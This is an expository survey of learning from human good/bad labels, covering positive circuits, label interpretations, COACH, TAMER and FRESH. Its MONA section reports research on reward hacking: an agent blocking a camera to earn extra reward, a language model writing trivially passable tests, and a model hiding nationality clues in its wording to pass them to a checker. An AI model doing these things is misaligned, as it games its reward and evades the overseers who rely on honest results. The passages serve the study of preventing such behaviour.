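Whether the loop matters in practice depends on how people label, and Knox and Stone found that they strongly favour praise. In Thomaz and Breazeal's kitchen study, 69.8% of the feedback was positive, and 16 of 18 people gave more positive than negative feedback even in the first quarter of the session, when the robot was generally at its worst. Knox and Stone added up the labels from 27 people who trained Tetris agents and 19 who trained Mountain Car agents. Forty-five of the 46 gave more reward than punishment, and the other gave equal amounts. Those 45 included eight people whose Tetris agents couldn't clear ten lines a game.

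Knox and Stone's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* calls the resulting difficulty the positive circuits problem. A positive circuit is a sequence of actions that brings the agent back to where it began with a total reward above zero. With a discount factor of 1, an agent can repeat the circuit forever for an infinite return, which exceeds any finite reward for reaching the goal. With a discount factor of 0.99, repeating a circuit that averages 0.5 reward per step is still worth about 50.

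Knox and Stone first looked for the problem in old data. They took the reward models fitted to the 19 Mountain Car trainers' labels and trained new agents on them with 15 different discount factors, for 4,000 episodes of at most 400 steps each. At a discount factor of 1, all 19 models produced agents that never got the car to the top by the end of training. At 0.99, the same happened with 18 of them. Knox and Stone watched five of the agents trained at 1, and all five were going round in circles. All 19 models also predicted more human reward per episode for the agents trained at 1 than for those trained at 0, so the agents trained at 1 were failing at the task even though they were doing well at what the designer had told them to maximise.

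The original trainers, however, had been working with a short-sighted agent. They might have labelled differently if they had seen the car circling.

### Training a far-sighted agent live

Knox and Stone therefore ran a second experiment in which people trained agents with different discount factors from the start. Trainers recruited online had to teach a simulated robot to find water as fast as possible in a maze of 30 cells, where the shortest path was 19 steps. One key gave +1 and another gave −1, but nobody told the trainers these values. The agent knew the layout of the maze and recalculated the value of every cell about 40 times per step, so it quickly found a nearly optimal policy for whatever reward model it had. Slow learning would therefore not explain an agent staying away from the water.

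After exclusions, 42 people remained, with 7 to 10 at each of five discount factors: 0, 0.7, 0.9, 0.99 and 1. Training ended when the agent had reached the water five times or taken 300 steps. The higher the discount factor, the fewer agents succeeded. The differences between 0 and 1 (p = 0.0006) and between 0 and 0.9 were significant, but the groups were too small to distinguish 0 from 0.7.

Of the 42 fitted reward models, 35 contained at least one positive circuit, even though the keys gave +1 and −1, which is enough in the corridor. This is probably partly because the program in this experiment updated its model after every step and counted a step without a key press as 0. A trainer who praised progress and let some wandering pass without comment was in effect using 1 and 0 for those steps.

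Some trainers adapted to the discount factor. When it was 0, all of them gave more reward than punishment, but at 0.99 and 1 most gave more punishment. One trainer in the 0.9 group reported that the robot responded only to the punishment key. Harsher training did not reliably eliminate positive circuits, since half of the trainers who gave mostly punishment still left one in the model.

### When reaching the goal isn't the end

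The agent avoids the goal because it stops receiving reward once it gets there. Knox and Stone removed this penalty by making the task continuing, so when the agent reaches the goal, it returns to the start and keeps collecting reward.

This helps in the corridor. With good at 1, bad at 0 and a discount factor of 0.9, an agent that always steps forward now earns 1 on every step, for a total of 10, while pacing still earns 5.26. Adding a constant to every reward no longer favours pacing, because the task never ends and the agent receives the constant on every step, whatever it does. Waiting is still a problem, because standing still also earns 10 if the trainer marks every pause good.

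Knox and Stone repeated the maze experiment in this form, with 107 people after exclusions. Success was now about equally common at every discount factor below 1, and a factor of 0.99 had the highest rate of complete success. *Learning Non-Myopically from Human-Generated Reward* describes this as the first time an agent had learned successfully from live human reward while looking far ahead.

They then tested what the successful agents had learned besides the route. They first started the agents in ten cells off the best path. At a discount factor of 0.99, 18 of 19 agents reached the water from all ten, and agents with lower discount factors did so less often. Next they blocked the best path near the goal. Nine of the 19 agents at 0.99 found another route, compared with one of 14 at 0.9 and none at lower values. Agents with different discount factors may have visited different cells during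 training, which could also explain the first result. The second result is harder to dismiss, because an agent that has learned only which action earns praise in each cell has no reason to take a detour. Some of the agents with high discount factors had evidently learned where they were supposed to end up.

### Larger tasks bring the problem back

A program can recalculate the value of all 30 cells many times a second, but most tasks have far too many states for that, so standard algorithms mainly update the states near the agent. Knox and Stone tested such an agent in the continuing maze with a discount factor of 0.99, using a planner that simulated paths of up to 40 steps from the agent's current cell. This agent took an average of 272 steps to first reach the water, compared with 93 for the agent that updated every cell.

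They suspect praise is again responsible. All values start at 0, and mostly positive labels raise the values of cells the agent has already visited. Unvisited cells stay at 0 and look worse, so the agent keeps returning to cells it has visited, and the trainer never gets to label the cells near the goal. Starting with optimistic values would encourage exploration, but the agent would then ignore the trainer for a long time. With this planner, a continuing task gave no clear improvement over separate episodes.

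Another experiment, with 59 people after exclusions, added a pit closer to the start than the water. All the agents had a discount factor of 0.99. As before, the agent that updated every cell did best in the continuing version. In the episodic version, it did worse than the agent with the weaker planner, probably because it was better at finding positive circuits. Improving the learning algorithm can therefore make the behaviour worse when the reward favours the wrong thing.

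Knox and Stone recommended using a low discount factor in practice and studying far-sighted agents in continuing tasks. The evidence for a low discount factor is fairly strong when a task has a goal that ends the episode. Their advice about continuing tasks is based mostly on results from one small maze, in which the agent already had a perfect map.

### MONA: looking one step ahead for safety

Knox and Stone favoured short-sighted agents because people's labels work badly when an agent adds them up far into the future. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) proposes short-sighted training for a different reason, to keep future AI systems from learning harmful plans. It aims to prevent reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward by doing something its designers would not want. Some hacks take several steps that each look harmless alone, so an overseer may be unable to recognise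 the plan, especially if the agent is more capable than the overseer.

MONA stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. In each state, the agent learns to choose the action that maximises

*r*ᴵ(*s*, *a*) + *r*ᴬ(*s*, *a*),

where *r*ᴵ is the immediate reward and *r*ᴬ is the overseer's approval, an estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. No later reward enters the sum, so the discount factor is effectively 0. Approval does the same job as a label in TAMER: the overseer looks ahead so that the agent doesn't have to. It could come from good-or-bad labels, but Farquhar and colleagues also allow finer scores, hand-written rules and judgements by another AI system.

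One of their three tests, Camera Dropbox, closely resembles the corridor problem, where the agent paced in front of its goal, because in both the agent can earn more by keeping the episode from ending. An agent on a small grid earns 1 for each box it pushes into a hole and loses 0.01 per step. A camera pointed at the hole ends the episode when it detects a box going in, so the agent can earn more by blocking the camera's view and then pushing in both boxes. An agent trained to look far enough ahead learned to do this, while one trained with MONA pushed in one box and left the camera alone.

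The other two experiments used a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, on tasks with two steps. In the first, the model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code that had to pass them. Ordinary reinforcement learning, which credited the first step with the reward from the second, taught the model to write tests that were correct but that almost any code would pass. MONA rewarded each step separately. Its agents earned less of the measured reward but wrote code that did better on a separate set of good tests.

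In the second, the model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality and then decided on the loan from the rewritten version. Farquhar and colleagues had built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct answer. The model trained by ordinary reinforcement learning learned to hide clues to the nationality in its wording, for instance by describing the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. The MONA model did not, and it scored about as well as possible without knowing the nationality.

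A mistake in one of the loan runs shows that the sign of a reward doesn't always matter. Farquhar and colleagues accidentally rewarded the model for mentioning nationality instead of penalizing it, and the results hardly changed. They think the model was already so reluctant to mention nationality that it seldom received the reward.

### What short-sighted training costs

MONA removes the incentive for plans that need several steps, but not for a single bad action that the overseer approves of. In the programming task, the model could still cheat within the second step by writing code that returned the expected answers without computing them. Farquhar and colleagues advise making each step no larger than the overseer can judge accurately.

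The agent also can't learn a good plan that the overseer fails to appreciate. Their example is Move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played against Lee Sedol. Top players at first thought it was a blunder, so an overseer would probably have marked it bad. Knox and Stone described the same burden on the trainer, but here the restriction is deliberate.

Approval must also come from the overseer's own judgement of the action. If the overseer instead lets the agent's plan play out and bases approval on the result, this brings back the incentive MONA is meant to remove. In the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues scored each rewritten application by letting a fixed copy of the model make the decision. The agent soon learned to pass nationality to the copy through the tone of its summary.

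In 2025, Farquhar and colleagues thought MONA was probably unnecessary for the systems of the time, because developers could still notice reward hacking and correct it. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), by MIRI, a research institute concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, reports that modern agents often cheat, sometimes after explicit instructions not to. This makes the problem more pressing, but it isn't necessarily an argument for MONA, because an agent can do one of MIRI's examples, hard-coding the answers to automated tests, in a single step.

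The Camera Dropbox results depended on approval calculated from a policy already known to behave well. In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) tried to replace this with approval learned from examples. In the data from the original experiments, ordinary reinforcement learning led to cheating 91.5% of the time, while MONA never led to cheating and produced the intended behaviour 99.9% of the time. Heath trained one classifier to predict the intended behaviour and another to predict cheating, and used the difference between their probabilities as the reward. The best agent trained this way never cheated but did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time.

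Heath's agent trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and most settings had only one run. Longer training might have produced an agent that did the task properly or one that learned to block the camera. Heath points out that an agent that fails at nearly everything has little opportunity to cheat.

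## What trainers mean by good and bad

The agent that paces up and down the corridor treats every "good" as reward to accumulate, but the trainer may have meant it only as a comment on one step. If so, the agent calculates correctly but misinterprets the label.

### Four readings of a label

Suppose the corridor trainer has in mind a task where reaching the goal is worth 1, every other step is worth 0, and the discount factor is 0.9. The agent is at the start, three steps from the goal. The table shows the number a label would stand for under each of four readings, first for an agent that steps forward or back at random and then for one that has learned to always go forward.

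| Reading | Forward, random agent | Forward, trained agent | Back, random agent | Back, trained agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate reward | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Action value | 0.39 | 0.81 | 0.15 | 0.66 |
| Advantage | +0.12 | 0 | −0.12 | −0.15 |
| Correctness | right | right | wrong | wrong |

If a label is an immediate reward, it measures only what the step itself achieved. Neither step achieves anything at the start of the corridor, so a trainer who labels this way stays silent until the agent reaches the goal. This silence means a reward of 0, and the agent should learn from it. The reward depends only on the task, so the same step should get the same label however good the agent becomes.

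An action value also covers everything that follows the step. If labels are action values, silence would mean that the trainer expects nothing of value from then on, and labels should rise as the agent improves, because a more capable agent gets more value from any position. A trained agent's step back is worth 0.66, more than a random agent's step forward, because the trained agent will turn round and walk to the goal. If the trainer always assumed perfect play after the current step, the labels would stay fixed as the agent improved. Both steps get a positive number under either assumption, which is awkward for a trainer who can only answer "good" or "bad".

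An advantage measures how much better or worse an action is than what the agent usually does. If labels are read this way, silence from the trainer means the agent is behaving as usual. Praise for a correct action should fade as the action becomes a habit, and once the agent behaves perfectly, every label should be zero or negative.

Under the correctness reading, a label marks whether the action matches the behaviour the trainer wants. It doesn't measure how good or bad the action is, and it changes only if the trainer wants different behaviour. A missing label gives no information about the action, unless the trainer tends to leave one kind of action unlabelled. A trainer might also stop labelling once the agent has clearly understood, as people stop repeating an instruction.

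TAMER is compatible with two of these readings. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017) notes that its labels can be read as action values under perfect play, because the agent takes the action with the highest predicted label. The agent would make the same choice if the labels marked the correct action.

### Reward as a message

In *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments* (2015), Ho, Littman and colleagues tested whether people teach as though the learner will try to collect as much reward as possible. They chose virtual dogs as learners because most people are familiar with dogs and few credit them with sophisticated reasoning.

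The dogs moved on a three-by-three grid of tiles. A path ran up the left side and along the top to a house in the top right corner, and a garden covered the other four tiles. Thirty-nine people, recruited online, had to teach the dogs to reach the house by the path. Each person watched 24 moves by 24 different dogs, which together covered every possible step from every tile. After each move, they set a slider between a mild shock (−1) and a few treats (+1), with scolding, doing nothing and praise in between.

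Ho and colleagues then added up each person's labels around a six-step loop that goes up the path, along the top, down through the garden and back to the start. If the total is positive, the loop is a positive circuit, and a far-sighted, reward-maximising dog would repeat it instead of entering the house. The totals averaged +1.20 and were positive for 36 of the 39 people. They also seemed to think a dog would find such a loop worthwhile, since 92% said it would rather have two scoldings followed by four praises than nothing.

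This is strong evidence that people don't design their labels for a reward-maximising learner, but they may not have foreseen the loop. In 2019 Ho, Cushman and colleagues, in *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, let people see the loop happen. In each of three experiments, 180 people trained a program that learned as they went along, over ten "days" of up to ten steps each. Four of the six programs maximised reward. The other two treated each label as evidence about which behaviour the teacher wanted, and worked out the most probable one.

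People taught the two inferring programs the whole task. The reward-maximising programs learned to stay on the path, but mostly went back and forth along it instead of entering the house. A simulated teacher succeeded with all six programs, including the reward-maximising ones, by rewarding only the final step into the house and punishing steps backwards or into the garden. The human teachers could have moved towards this by cutting their rewards for steps along the path, but they cut them no more for the programs that went back and forth collecting them than for the others. Replacing the dog with a four-year-old boy who had to reach the bathroom without crossing a white carpet made little difference.

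This seems to conflict with Knox and Stone's maze study, in which trainers punished far-sighted agents more. But Knox and Stone counted all labels, including those for wandering, while Ho and colleagues looked at rewards for correct steps toward the goal. People may punish a misbehaving learner more while still praising the steps they consider right.

Another possible explanation is that people use words as messages and treats as rewards, and that the slider mixed the two. Ho and colleagues gave 40 people a slider with only physical responses (shock, tap, rub, biscuit) and another 40 a slider with only verbal responses. Labels from 36 people in the first group and 35 in the second contained at least one profitable loop. In a related result, Sarin, Ho and colleagues report in *Punishment* that people expect a punishment that carries a message but costs the recipient nothing to work as well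 as one that imposes a cost.

This evidence counts against the immediate-reward reading, but it supports the correctness reading less strongly than the 2019 title suggests. When Ho and colleagues grouped the 39 people in the first experiment by their patterns of labels, they found two large groups of similar size. One rewarded correct steps and punished incorrect ones. The other rewarded almost any step onto a path tile, including steps away from the house. Most people in this second group had mentioned the house when describing the task beforehand, so they had not misunderstood it. Ho and colleagues suggest that this group was teaching "stay on the path" as a first lesson, or expected the dogs to learn about types of tile. A program that treated each of their labels as a judgment of whether the action was correct would have learned that walking away from the house was correct.

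### Praise fades, but not to nothing

The first experiment couldn't show whether labels change as a learner improves, because its 24 dogs had no history. In the second, 37 people trained a single dog for eight days, and Ho and colleagues scripted its moves. The dog moved at random for two days, improved over the next three and behaved perfectly on days six and seven. On day eight it walked the six-step loop. Rewards for correct steps fell over time. The loop still earned +0.67 on average, about half as much as in the first experiment, and 24 of the 37 people gave it a positive total.

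A longer version, with 41 people, gave the dog seven perfect days in a row. When it then walked the loop, the average total was +0.19, which was not distinguishable from zero. But the correct steps in the loop still earned about 0.43 each, on a scale where praise was 0.5. Under the advantage reading they should have earned zero, since the dog had been taking them without fail for a week, while the correctness reading predicts no decline. The decline doesn't prove that people were tracking the dog's progress, because trainers might also become less generous when bored or tired.

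Trainers can at least tell how good the learner is, as both the advantage and the action-value readings require. After each day in the eight-day experiment, people rated the dog's ability, and on average their ratings had a correlation of about 0.95 with the true probability that it would deliberately choose the best step. They were worse at judging how much it had improved since the day before. The correlation for improvement was 0.85 in the 2015 paper but only 0.44 in the 2019 analysis of the same 37 people.

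### One step, three reactions

MacGlashan and colleagues designed an experiment whose results tiredness could not explain. They asked people online to train a virtual dog to reach a yellow tile as fast as possible without crossing green ones. They told each person that the dog was already "bad", "alright" or "good" at the task, and showed examples of each. A bad dog walked straight through the green tiles, an alright dog avoided them but took a needlessly long route, and a good dog took the shortest permitted route.

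Everybody trained a dog for three episodes and labelled every step on a slider from −50 to 50, with "do nothing" at zero. In the first two episodes, the dog's performance was bad in one group, alright in another and good in the third. In the last episode it was alright in every group, whatever feedback the dog had received, so the dog seemed to improve, hold steady or get worse. MacGlashan and colleagues compared the labels for the first step of the last episode, which was the same in all three groups.

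| Dog's earlier behaviour | Mean label | Median label |
|---|---|---|
| Bad (now improving) | +9.8 | +24 |
| Alright (steady) | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Good (now getting worse) | −10.8 | −18 |

The improving dogs got significantly better labels than the other two groups, and the typical reaction to them was praise instead of scolding. The correctness reading can't explain this, because the step was equally right or wrong each time. A reward that depends only on the task can't explain it either. The improving group's mean is well below its median, so some people must have scolded the dog quite hard even though most praised it.

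MacGlashan and colleagues conclude that the advantage is a good model of human feedback, but their data fit it only in part. If a dog always takes a certain step, the advantage of that step is zero, so the steady dogs should have received labels near zero. Instead, their average label was clearly below zero and the lowest of any group. The dogs that got worse should have received lower labels than the steady dogs, but their average was higher, though the difference was not significant.

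A mixture fits the numbers better. People seem to judge a step mainly against the behaviour they want, and then give credit for progress. Trainers of the steady dogs may also have lost patience with a dog that had ignored two episodes of scolding. If so, their labels depended on the training history as well as the dog's current policy.

Professional animal trainers learn to label this way on purpose. MacGlashan and colleagues cite a textbook on behaviour modification that recommends gradually reducing rewards for an established habit, giving larger rewards for larger improvements, and praising an imperfect action only while it is still an improvement. Learners also seem to expect labels to depend on their ability. Ho and colleagues describe earlier experiments in which people took praise as a bad sign, and criticism as a good one, if they believed the teacher knew how able they were.

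### A label as a choice between two behaviours

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, offer a formula for labels that depend on expectations. They treat all human feedback as a choice from a set of options, each of which corresponds to some robot behaviour. The person is more likely to choose an option the more reward its behaviour would earn. In a comparison, the options are the two behaviours on display. With a good-or-bad label, the person sees only one behaviour, so Jeon and colleagues supply the other. Choosing "good" amounts to choosing what the robot did, and choosing "bad" amounts to choosing what the person had expected it to do. The probability of "good" is then

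P(good) = e^(β *r*(did)) / (e^(β *r*(did)) + e^(β *r*(expected))),

where *r* is the total reward of a whole stretch of behaviour and β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. With β at 1, behaviour worth 10 gets a "good" 88% of the time if the person expected 8, and 50% of the time if they expected 10.

Of the four readings, this formula is closest to the advantage, provided that people expect the robot to do what it usually does, though it covers whole trajectories rather than single actions. In a footnote, Jeon and colleagues describe a variant that scores single actions by their value under the best policy, which is closer to labelling one step. If people instead expect perfect behaviour, the formula no longer works, because nothing the robot does can exceed that expectation and even a flawless robot would get a "good" only half the time. The same happens to a robot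 whose correct behaviour has become routine. Real trainers tend to fall silent in that position, but the formula allows only "good" or "bad".

The model does solve one problem with the advantage reading. Labels that change with the agent's behaviour can't serve directly as a fixed reward, but here they are evidence about a reward function that stays the same. If the person says "good" less often because their expectations have risen, the fitted reward need not fall. But the designer has to know what the person expected, which nobody records. Jeon and colleagues warn that a wrong guess about the hidden options can lead to a wrong reward.

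### COACH

MacGlashan and colleagues built COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans), an algorithm that doesn't fit a reward function. In standard actor-critic learning, one part of the program, the actor, chooses actions and another, the critic, estimates how much better or worse each one was than expected. The program then makes the better actions more likely. COACH adapts this method by having a person replace the critic.

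The policy depends on a list of adjustable numbers, θ. When the agent takes action *a* in state *s* and the trainer responds with a label *f*, the program changes them by

θ ← θ + α × *f* × ∇ log π(*a* | *s*).

The last term is the direction to change θ to make the action more probable, and α is again a small step size. In ordinary actor-critic learning, *f* would be the critic's estimate of the advantage.

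Suppose the agent keeps one preference for forward and one for back, currently equal, so it chooses each half the time. With α at 0.1, a label of +1 on a forward step raises the preference for forward by 0.05 and lowers the preference for back by 0.05, and the probability of going forward rises from 50% to 52.5%. If forward already has a probability of 95%, the same label changes each preference by only 0.005. A positive label never makes the action less likely. Silence counts as 0 and changes nothing, so COACH, unlike TAMER, needs no rule to skip silent steps.

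The method also works, on average, if the labels are action values, because subtracting the same number from every label in a state doesn't change the average update. In the earlier Tetris example, placement X leads to 10 further lines, placement Y leads to 6, and the agent picks each half the time. With labels of 10 and 6, the preference for X rises by α × (0.5 × 10 × 0.5 − 0.5 × 6 × 0.5) = α on an average turn. With the advantages, +2 and −2, it rises by α × (0.5 × 2 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 2 × 0.5), which is also α.

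MacGlashan and colleagues show that with labels of either kind, the policy converges to a local optimum, a policy that no small change would improve. This guarantee requires labels of the right size. A trainer who presses "good" or "bad" gives only the sign of the advantage, which pushes each action in the right direction but gives trivial mistakes as much weight as serious ones.

In live training, where TAMER spreads each label over a range of possible delays, COACH assumes a fixed delay of *d* steps and then lets the label reach further back through an eligibility trace, a running total of the directions for past actions:

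*e* ← λ*e* + ∇ log π(*a* | *s*), for the action taken *d* steps ago,

θ ← θ + α × *f* × *e*.

The decay rate λ lies between 0 and 1. At 0, a label affects only one step. At 0.95, an action taken ten steps earlier still gets 60% of the full weight. COACH can keep several traces with different decay rates, so that one kind of label applies to the last moment and another to a long sequence.

### Simulated trainers with different habits

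MacGlashan and colleagues compared COACH, TAMER and Q-learning, a standard algorithm that learns action values from reward, on an 8-by-5 grid. The agent started in one corner and had to reach the next corner along the same edge. The six cells in between were off limits. They used three artificial trainers instead of people, corresponding to three of the four readings.

The task trainer gave +5 for reaching the goal, −1 for entering a forbidden cell and 0 otherwise. The action trainer used the same values but added +1 for each step that matched the best policy. The improvement trainer gave the exact advantage under the agent's current policy. MacGlashan and colleagues ran each combination 99 times and recorded how many steps the agent typically took to reach the goal.

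| Trainer | Q-learning | TAMER | COACH, λ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Learns well | Can fail to learn | Poor |
| Action | Performs badly | Best, by a little | Good |
| Improvement | Slow; 14% of runs still poor after 100 episodes | Very poor at first; 29% of runs never improve | Best |

COACH did badly with the task trainer because λ was 0, so the reward at the goal could not affect earlier steps. Raising λ to 0.9 fixed this, although Q-learning was still faster. Q-learning failed with the action trainer because it avoided ending the episode. That trainer gave most wrong steps a 0 rather than a −1, as in the coding that makes the corridor agent pace. Q-learning might have done better with a harsher trainer.

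Each algorithm did best with the labels it was designed for. The case for COACH is that it also did well with the action trainer's labels, whereas TAMER did poorly with the improvement trainer's. But the TAMER in this comparison differs slightly from the original. MacGlashan and colleagues write its update as adding a fraction of each label to the action's score, whereas the original moves the score towards the label. They also assumed that every label referred to the latest action, which was true of their artificial trainers.

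### A reward that weakened the rewarded action

MacGlashan and colleagues ran a hardware test on a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot with a camera. Every 33 milliseconds, the robot chose between moving forward, moving backward, turning either way and doing nothing. The trainer held a games controller with buttons for +1, +4 and −1. The delay was six steps, or about 0.2 seconds. The +1 and −1 buttons used a trace with λ at 0.95, which fades within a few seconds. The +4 button used 0.9999, so a step from a minute earlier still has more than 80% of its weight.

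COACH learned five behaviours, each in under two minutes. Three were simple reactions to a pink ball, such as following it or hiding from it. The other two built on earlier lessons. In one, the trainer taught the robot to approach the ball and then turn away, taught it the same with a cylinder, and then put out both, so the robot went back and forth between them. In the other, the trainer used the ball to lure the robot to the cylinder and pressed +4 when it arrived, which reinforced the whole approach.

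TAMER learned the three simple behaviours but neither of the other two. It tended to forget old lessons when it learned new ones, and it could not reinforce a long sequence with one label. MacGlashan and colleagues then built a case to show why it forgets. The robot was supposed to stay still whenever it saw the ball and move forward when it saw only the cylinder. The trainer taught it to stay by pressing the reward button many times quickly, which added up to one large label, and then taught it to move towards the cylinder. When both objects were in view, the robot correctly stayed still. The trainer rewarded it with a single press, after which it moved forward.

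The rule for fitting TAMER's reward function explains this. Suppose the program predicted a label of 4 for staying and 3 for moving forward. If the trainer gives staying a label of 1, the label is positive but smaller than predicted, so the program lowers its prediction for staying. If it closes 40% of the gap, the prediction falls to 4 − 0.4 × 3 = 2.8, and moving forward now has the higher prediction. Under COACH, any positive label for staying would have strengthened that action.

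The problem comes from fitting sizes by squared error, not from fitting a reward function. A classifier that reads each label as "good" or "bad" would have raised its estimate after the single press, because under cross-entropy a "good" label always pushes the estimate up. Such a classifier would still have trouble with a trainer who first praises an imperfect action and later scolds it, because the older "good" labels would still push the estimate up.

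The robot results are a demonstration rather than a fair comparison of COACH and TAMER. The only trainer was one of the paper's co-authors, who deliberately reduced rewards for established habits and gave larger rewards for larger improvements. COACH assumes this pattern of feedback, which is also the pattern most likely to make TAMER unlearn. Trainers who knew neither algorithm might have obtained a smaller difference.

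### Deep COACH

COACH's policy on the robot was a simple function of hand-built image features. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019), Arumugam, Lee and colleagues replaced it with a neural network that chose actions from raw screen images in Minecraft. They first trained an encoder on 10,000 images and then froze it, an approach also used in Deep TAMER. Labels were +1 or −1, and 0 meant no feedback.

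Two changes made the agent respond quickly to a small number of labels. First, the program stored each label with up to ten steps that led to it, and learned from these stored windows repeatedly. Second, it rewarded the policy for staying close to random, a technique called entropy regularisation. The agent always took its most probable action, so a trainer saw consistent behaviour, but that action was only slightly more probable than the others, so a few labels could change which one the agent took. Without entropy regularisation, Arumugam and colleagues saw the original COACH get stuck repeating one action, which no amount of feedback could change.

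The agent learned to walk to a gold block, and to patrol the edge of a room clockwise, in 10 to 15 minutes and with fewer than 100 labels. Deep TAMER also learned to reach the block within a few episodes, but on patrol it kept stopping. Two of the paper's authors were the trainers. Most of their early labels on the gold-block task were negative, unlike the praise from Knox and Stone's trainers, and they labelled less and less as the agent improved. Arumugam and colleagues take the decline as a sign that the feedback depended on the policy. But trainers who know how an algorithm works can easily label in the way it assumes, and the decline also fits the correctness reading, because trainers have less to punish when the agent makes fewer mistakes.

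The stored windows don't fit well with the theory behind COACH. If a label is an advantage, it compares an action with the agent's usual behaviour at the time, so it goes out of date when that behaviour changes. Praise given to placement X while it was still unusual would keep pushing the agent towards X even after its advantage had fallen to zero. Deep COACH corrects for changes in how often the agent takes the stored actions, but not for changes in what their labels should be. In practice, it treats old labels as lasting judgements that an action is right or wrong. This may be harmless if trainers mostly label correctness.

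### Episodic COACH

Since nobody knows in advance how a trainer will label actions, Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021), in *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, looked for a version of COACH that works with three kinds of label: immediate rewards, correctness labels coded as 1 and 0, and advantages. In the abstract they report that COACH can behave suboptimally with all three, but in the body they accept that it should converge with advantages, as MacGlashan and colleagues had argued.

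They fault COACH for ignoring the discount factor, γ. In their example, an agent can go left for a reward of 4 and then 10, or right for a reward of 10 and then nothing. Left is worth 4 + 10γ and right is worth 10, so left is better only if γ is above 0.6. COACH with a long trace behaves as though γ were 1 and always goes left, which is a mistake if the trainer cares mainly about the near future.

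Their variant, E-COACH (episodic COACH), sets λ to 1 and multiplies the update at step *t* of each episode by γ^*t*. Shah and colleagues prove that it converges for all three kinds of label. In simulations on a 10-by-10 grid, with no labels from people, E-COACH and Q-learning did well with all three kinds, while TAMER did badly with immediate rewards and had some difficulty with advantages. The γ^*t* factor could also be a problem in live training, because with γ at 0.9 a label on the fiftieth step of an episode has about half a percent of the weight of a label on the first.

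With λ at 1, every action gets credit for all the labels that come after it, so E-COACH adds labels up as if they were rewards. This is harmless if the labels are advantages, since future advantages average out to zero. For correctness labels, the proof assumes that an agent that always acts correctly receives 1 on every step forever. That holds if the task never ends, or if the trainer keeps marking actions good after the agent has reached the goal. In the corridor, the labels stop at the goal, so pacing again earns the highest total. An agent trained on the same labels by COACH with λ at 0 would learn to walk to the goal, because each "good" makes a forward step more likely and a 0 changes nothing.

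## Adding the labels to a reward the environment already gives

Many tasks already have a reward, such as the score in a video game. This reward is usually the right thing to maximise, but it may arrive so late or so rarely that the agent learns very slowly. Labels arrive sooner but contain mistakes. Knox and Stone (2010), in *Combining Manual Feedback with Subsequent MDP Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning*, call human feedback "informationally rich yet flawed" and the environment's reward "poor yet flawless". An agent that used both could learn quickly from the trainer at first and later outperform them.

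The obvious approach is to turn the labels into reward and add that to the environment's score, which researchers call reward shaping. The kitchen robot and GUIDE both did this. But the policy with the highest total may not have the highest score.

### FRESH

*FRESH* (Xiao, Clark and colleagues, 2020) used reward shaping in two Atari games where the score comes late. The points for knocking down every pin in Bowling arrive only after the next turn, and the reward for passing through gates in Skiing only at the end of the run.

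The trainer labels recordings instead of live play, so the program doesn't have to estimate which action a late key press refers to. The trainer can mark an action good or bad, mark the state itself good or bad, choose "not sure", or skip the rest of the recording. The agent learns nothing from the last two, but they save time and keep the trainer's guesses out of the data. Xiao and colleagues started with 100 recordings of random play and collected 500 labels for Bowling and 5,000 for Skiing before the agent began training, then collected more every 30 games. Trainers gave only about one "good" label for every five "bad", probably in part because random play contains little to praise.

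A neural network learns from these labels to give each action in a state a probability, *f*, of being the best one. The probabilities add up to 1. A "good" label on action *a* has a loss of −ln *f*(*a*), and a "bad" label has a loss of −ln(1 − *f*(*a*)). Suppose all four Bowling actions start at 0.25. Marking one of them good raises its probability and lowers the other three, and marking it bad does the opposite, so each label also affects actions the trainer has not judged. This is a problem when two actions are equally good. If the trainer praises both equally often, each ends up near 0.5, and only the one with the slightly higher probability counts as the best.

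Xiao and colleagues gave the network ten output branches, trained each on a different random part of the labels, and averaged their predictions. If the branches disagreed too much, the program ignored the prediction. The agent's reward was

reward = game reward + 0.2 × action bonus + 0.1 × state bonus.

The action bonus is 1 if the agent takes the action the network predicts is best and the branches agree closely enough, and 0 otherwise. The state bonus is 1 if the network confidently predicts that the next state is good. The agent learns from the total reward using Double DQN, a standard deep reinforcement learning algorithm.

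In Bowling, FRESH agents averaged 187 points, 21.4% more than a human expert. Published results were 70.5 for Double DQN, which used no labels, and about 180 for Deep TAMER. In Skiing, where scores are negative and closer to zero is better, FRESH agents averaged −4400, the same as the expert. Algorithms that used only the game's reward did poorly there too, even after more than 100 million frames.

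Deep TAMER scored about 180 without using the game's score, so the Bowling result is weak evidence that adding labels to a score works better than using labels alone. The Skiing result is better evidence, because FRESH agents outscored a player that always took the action the network predicted was best. They must have learned something from the game that they hadn't learned from the labels.

Xiao and colleagues also retrained the Bowling agents with parts of the method changed. Agents with only action labels did slightly worse than agents with both action and state labels, but still beat the expert. Agents with only state labels scored poorly. Agents with a single branch scored below the expert on average, and their results were erratic. Five or twenty branches also did worse than ten.

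FRESH's measure of agreement between branches is flawed because it makes the reward depend on how the actions are numbered, which is arbitrary. The program takes the standard deviation of the numbers of the branches' preferred actions, and the agent can get the bonus only if the result is below 1. Suppose five branches prefer action 1 and five prefer action 2. The standard deviation is 0.53, so the agent can get the bonus even though the branches are evenly split. If the second five prefer action 4 instead, the standard deviation is 1.58 and the agent gets no bonus.

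A stricter limit doesn't fix this. With a limit of 0.5, the program accepts a prediction when three of the ten branches pick the neighbouring number, but rejects it when one branch picks a number three away. The limit of 1 let through about 97% of the action predictions, so the flaw probably did little harm in Bowling. Counting how many branches agree would avoid it.

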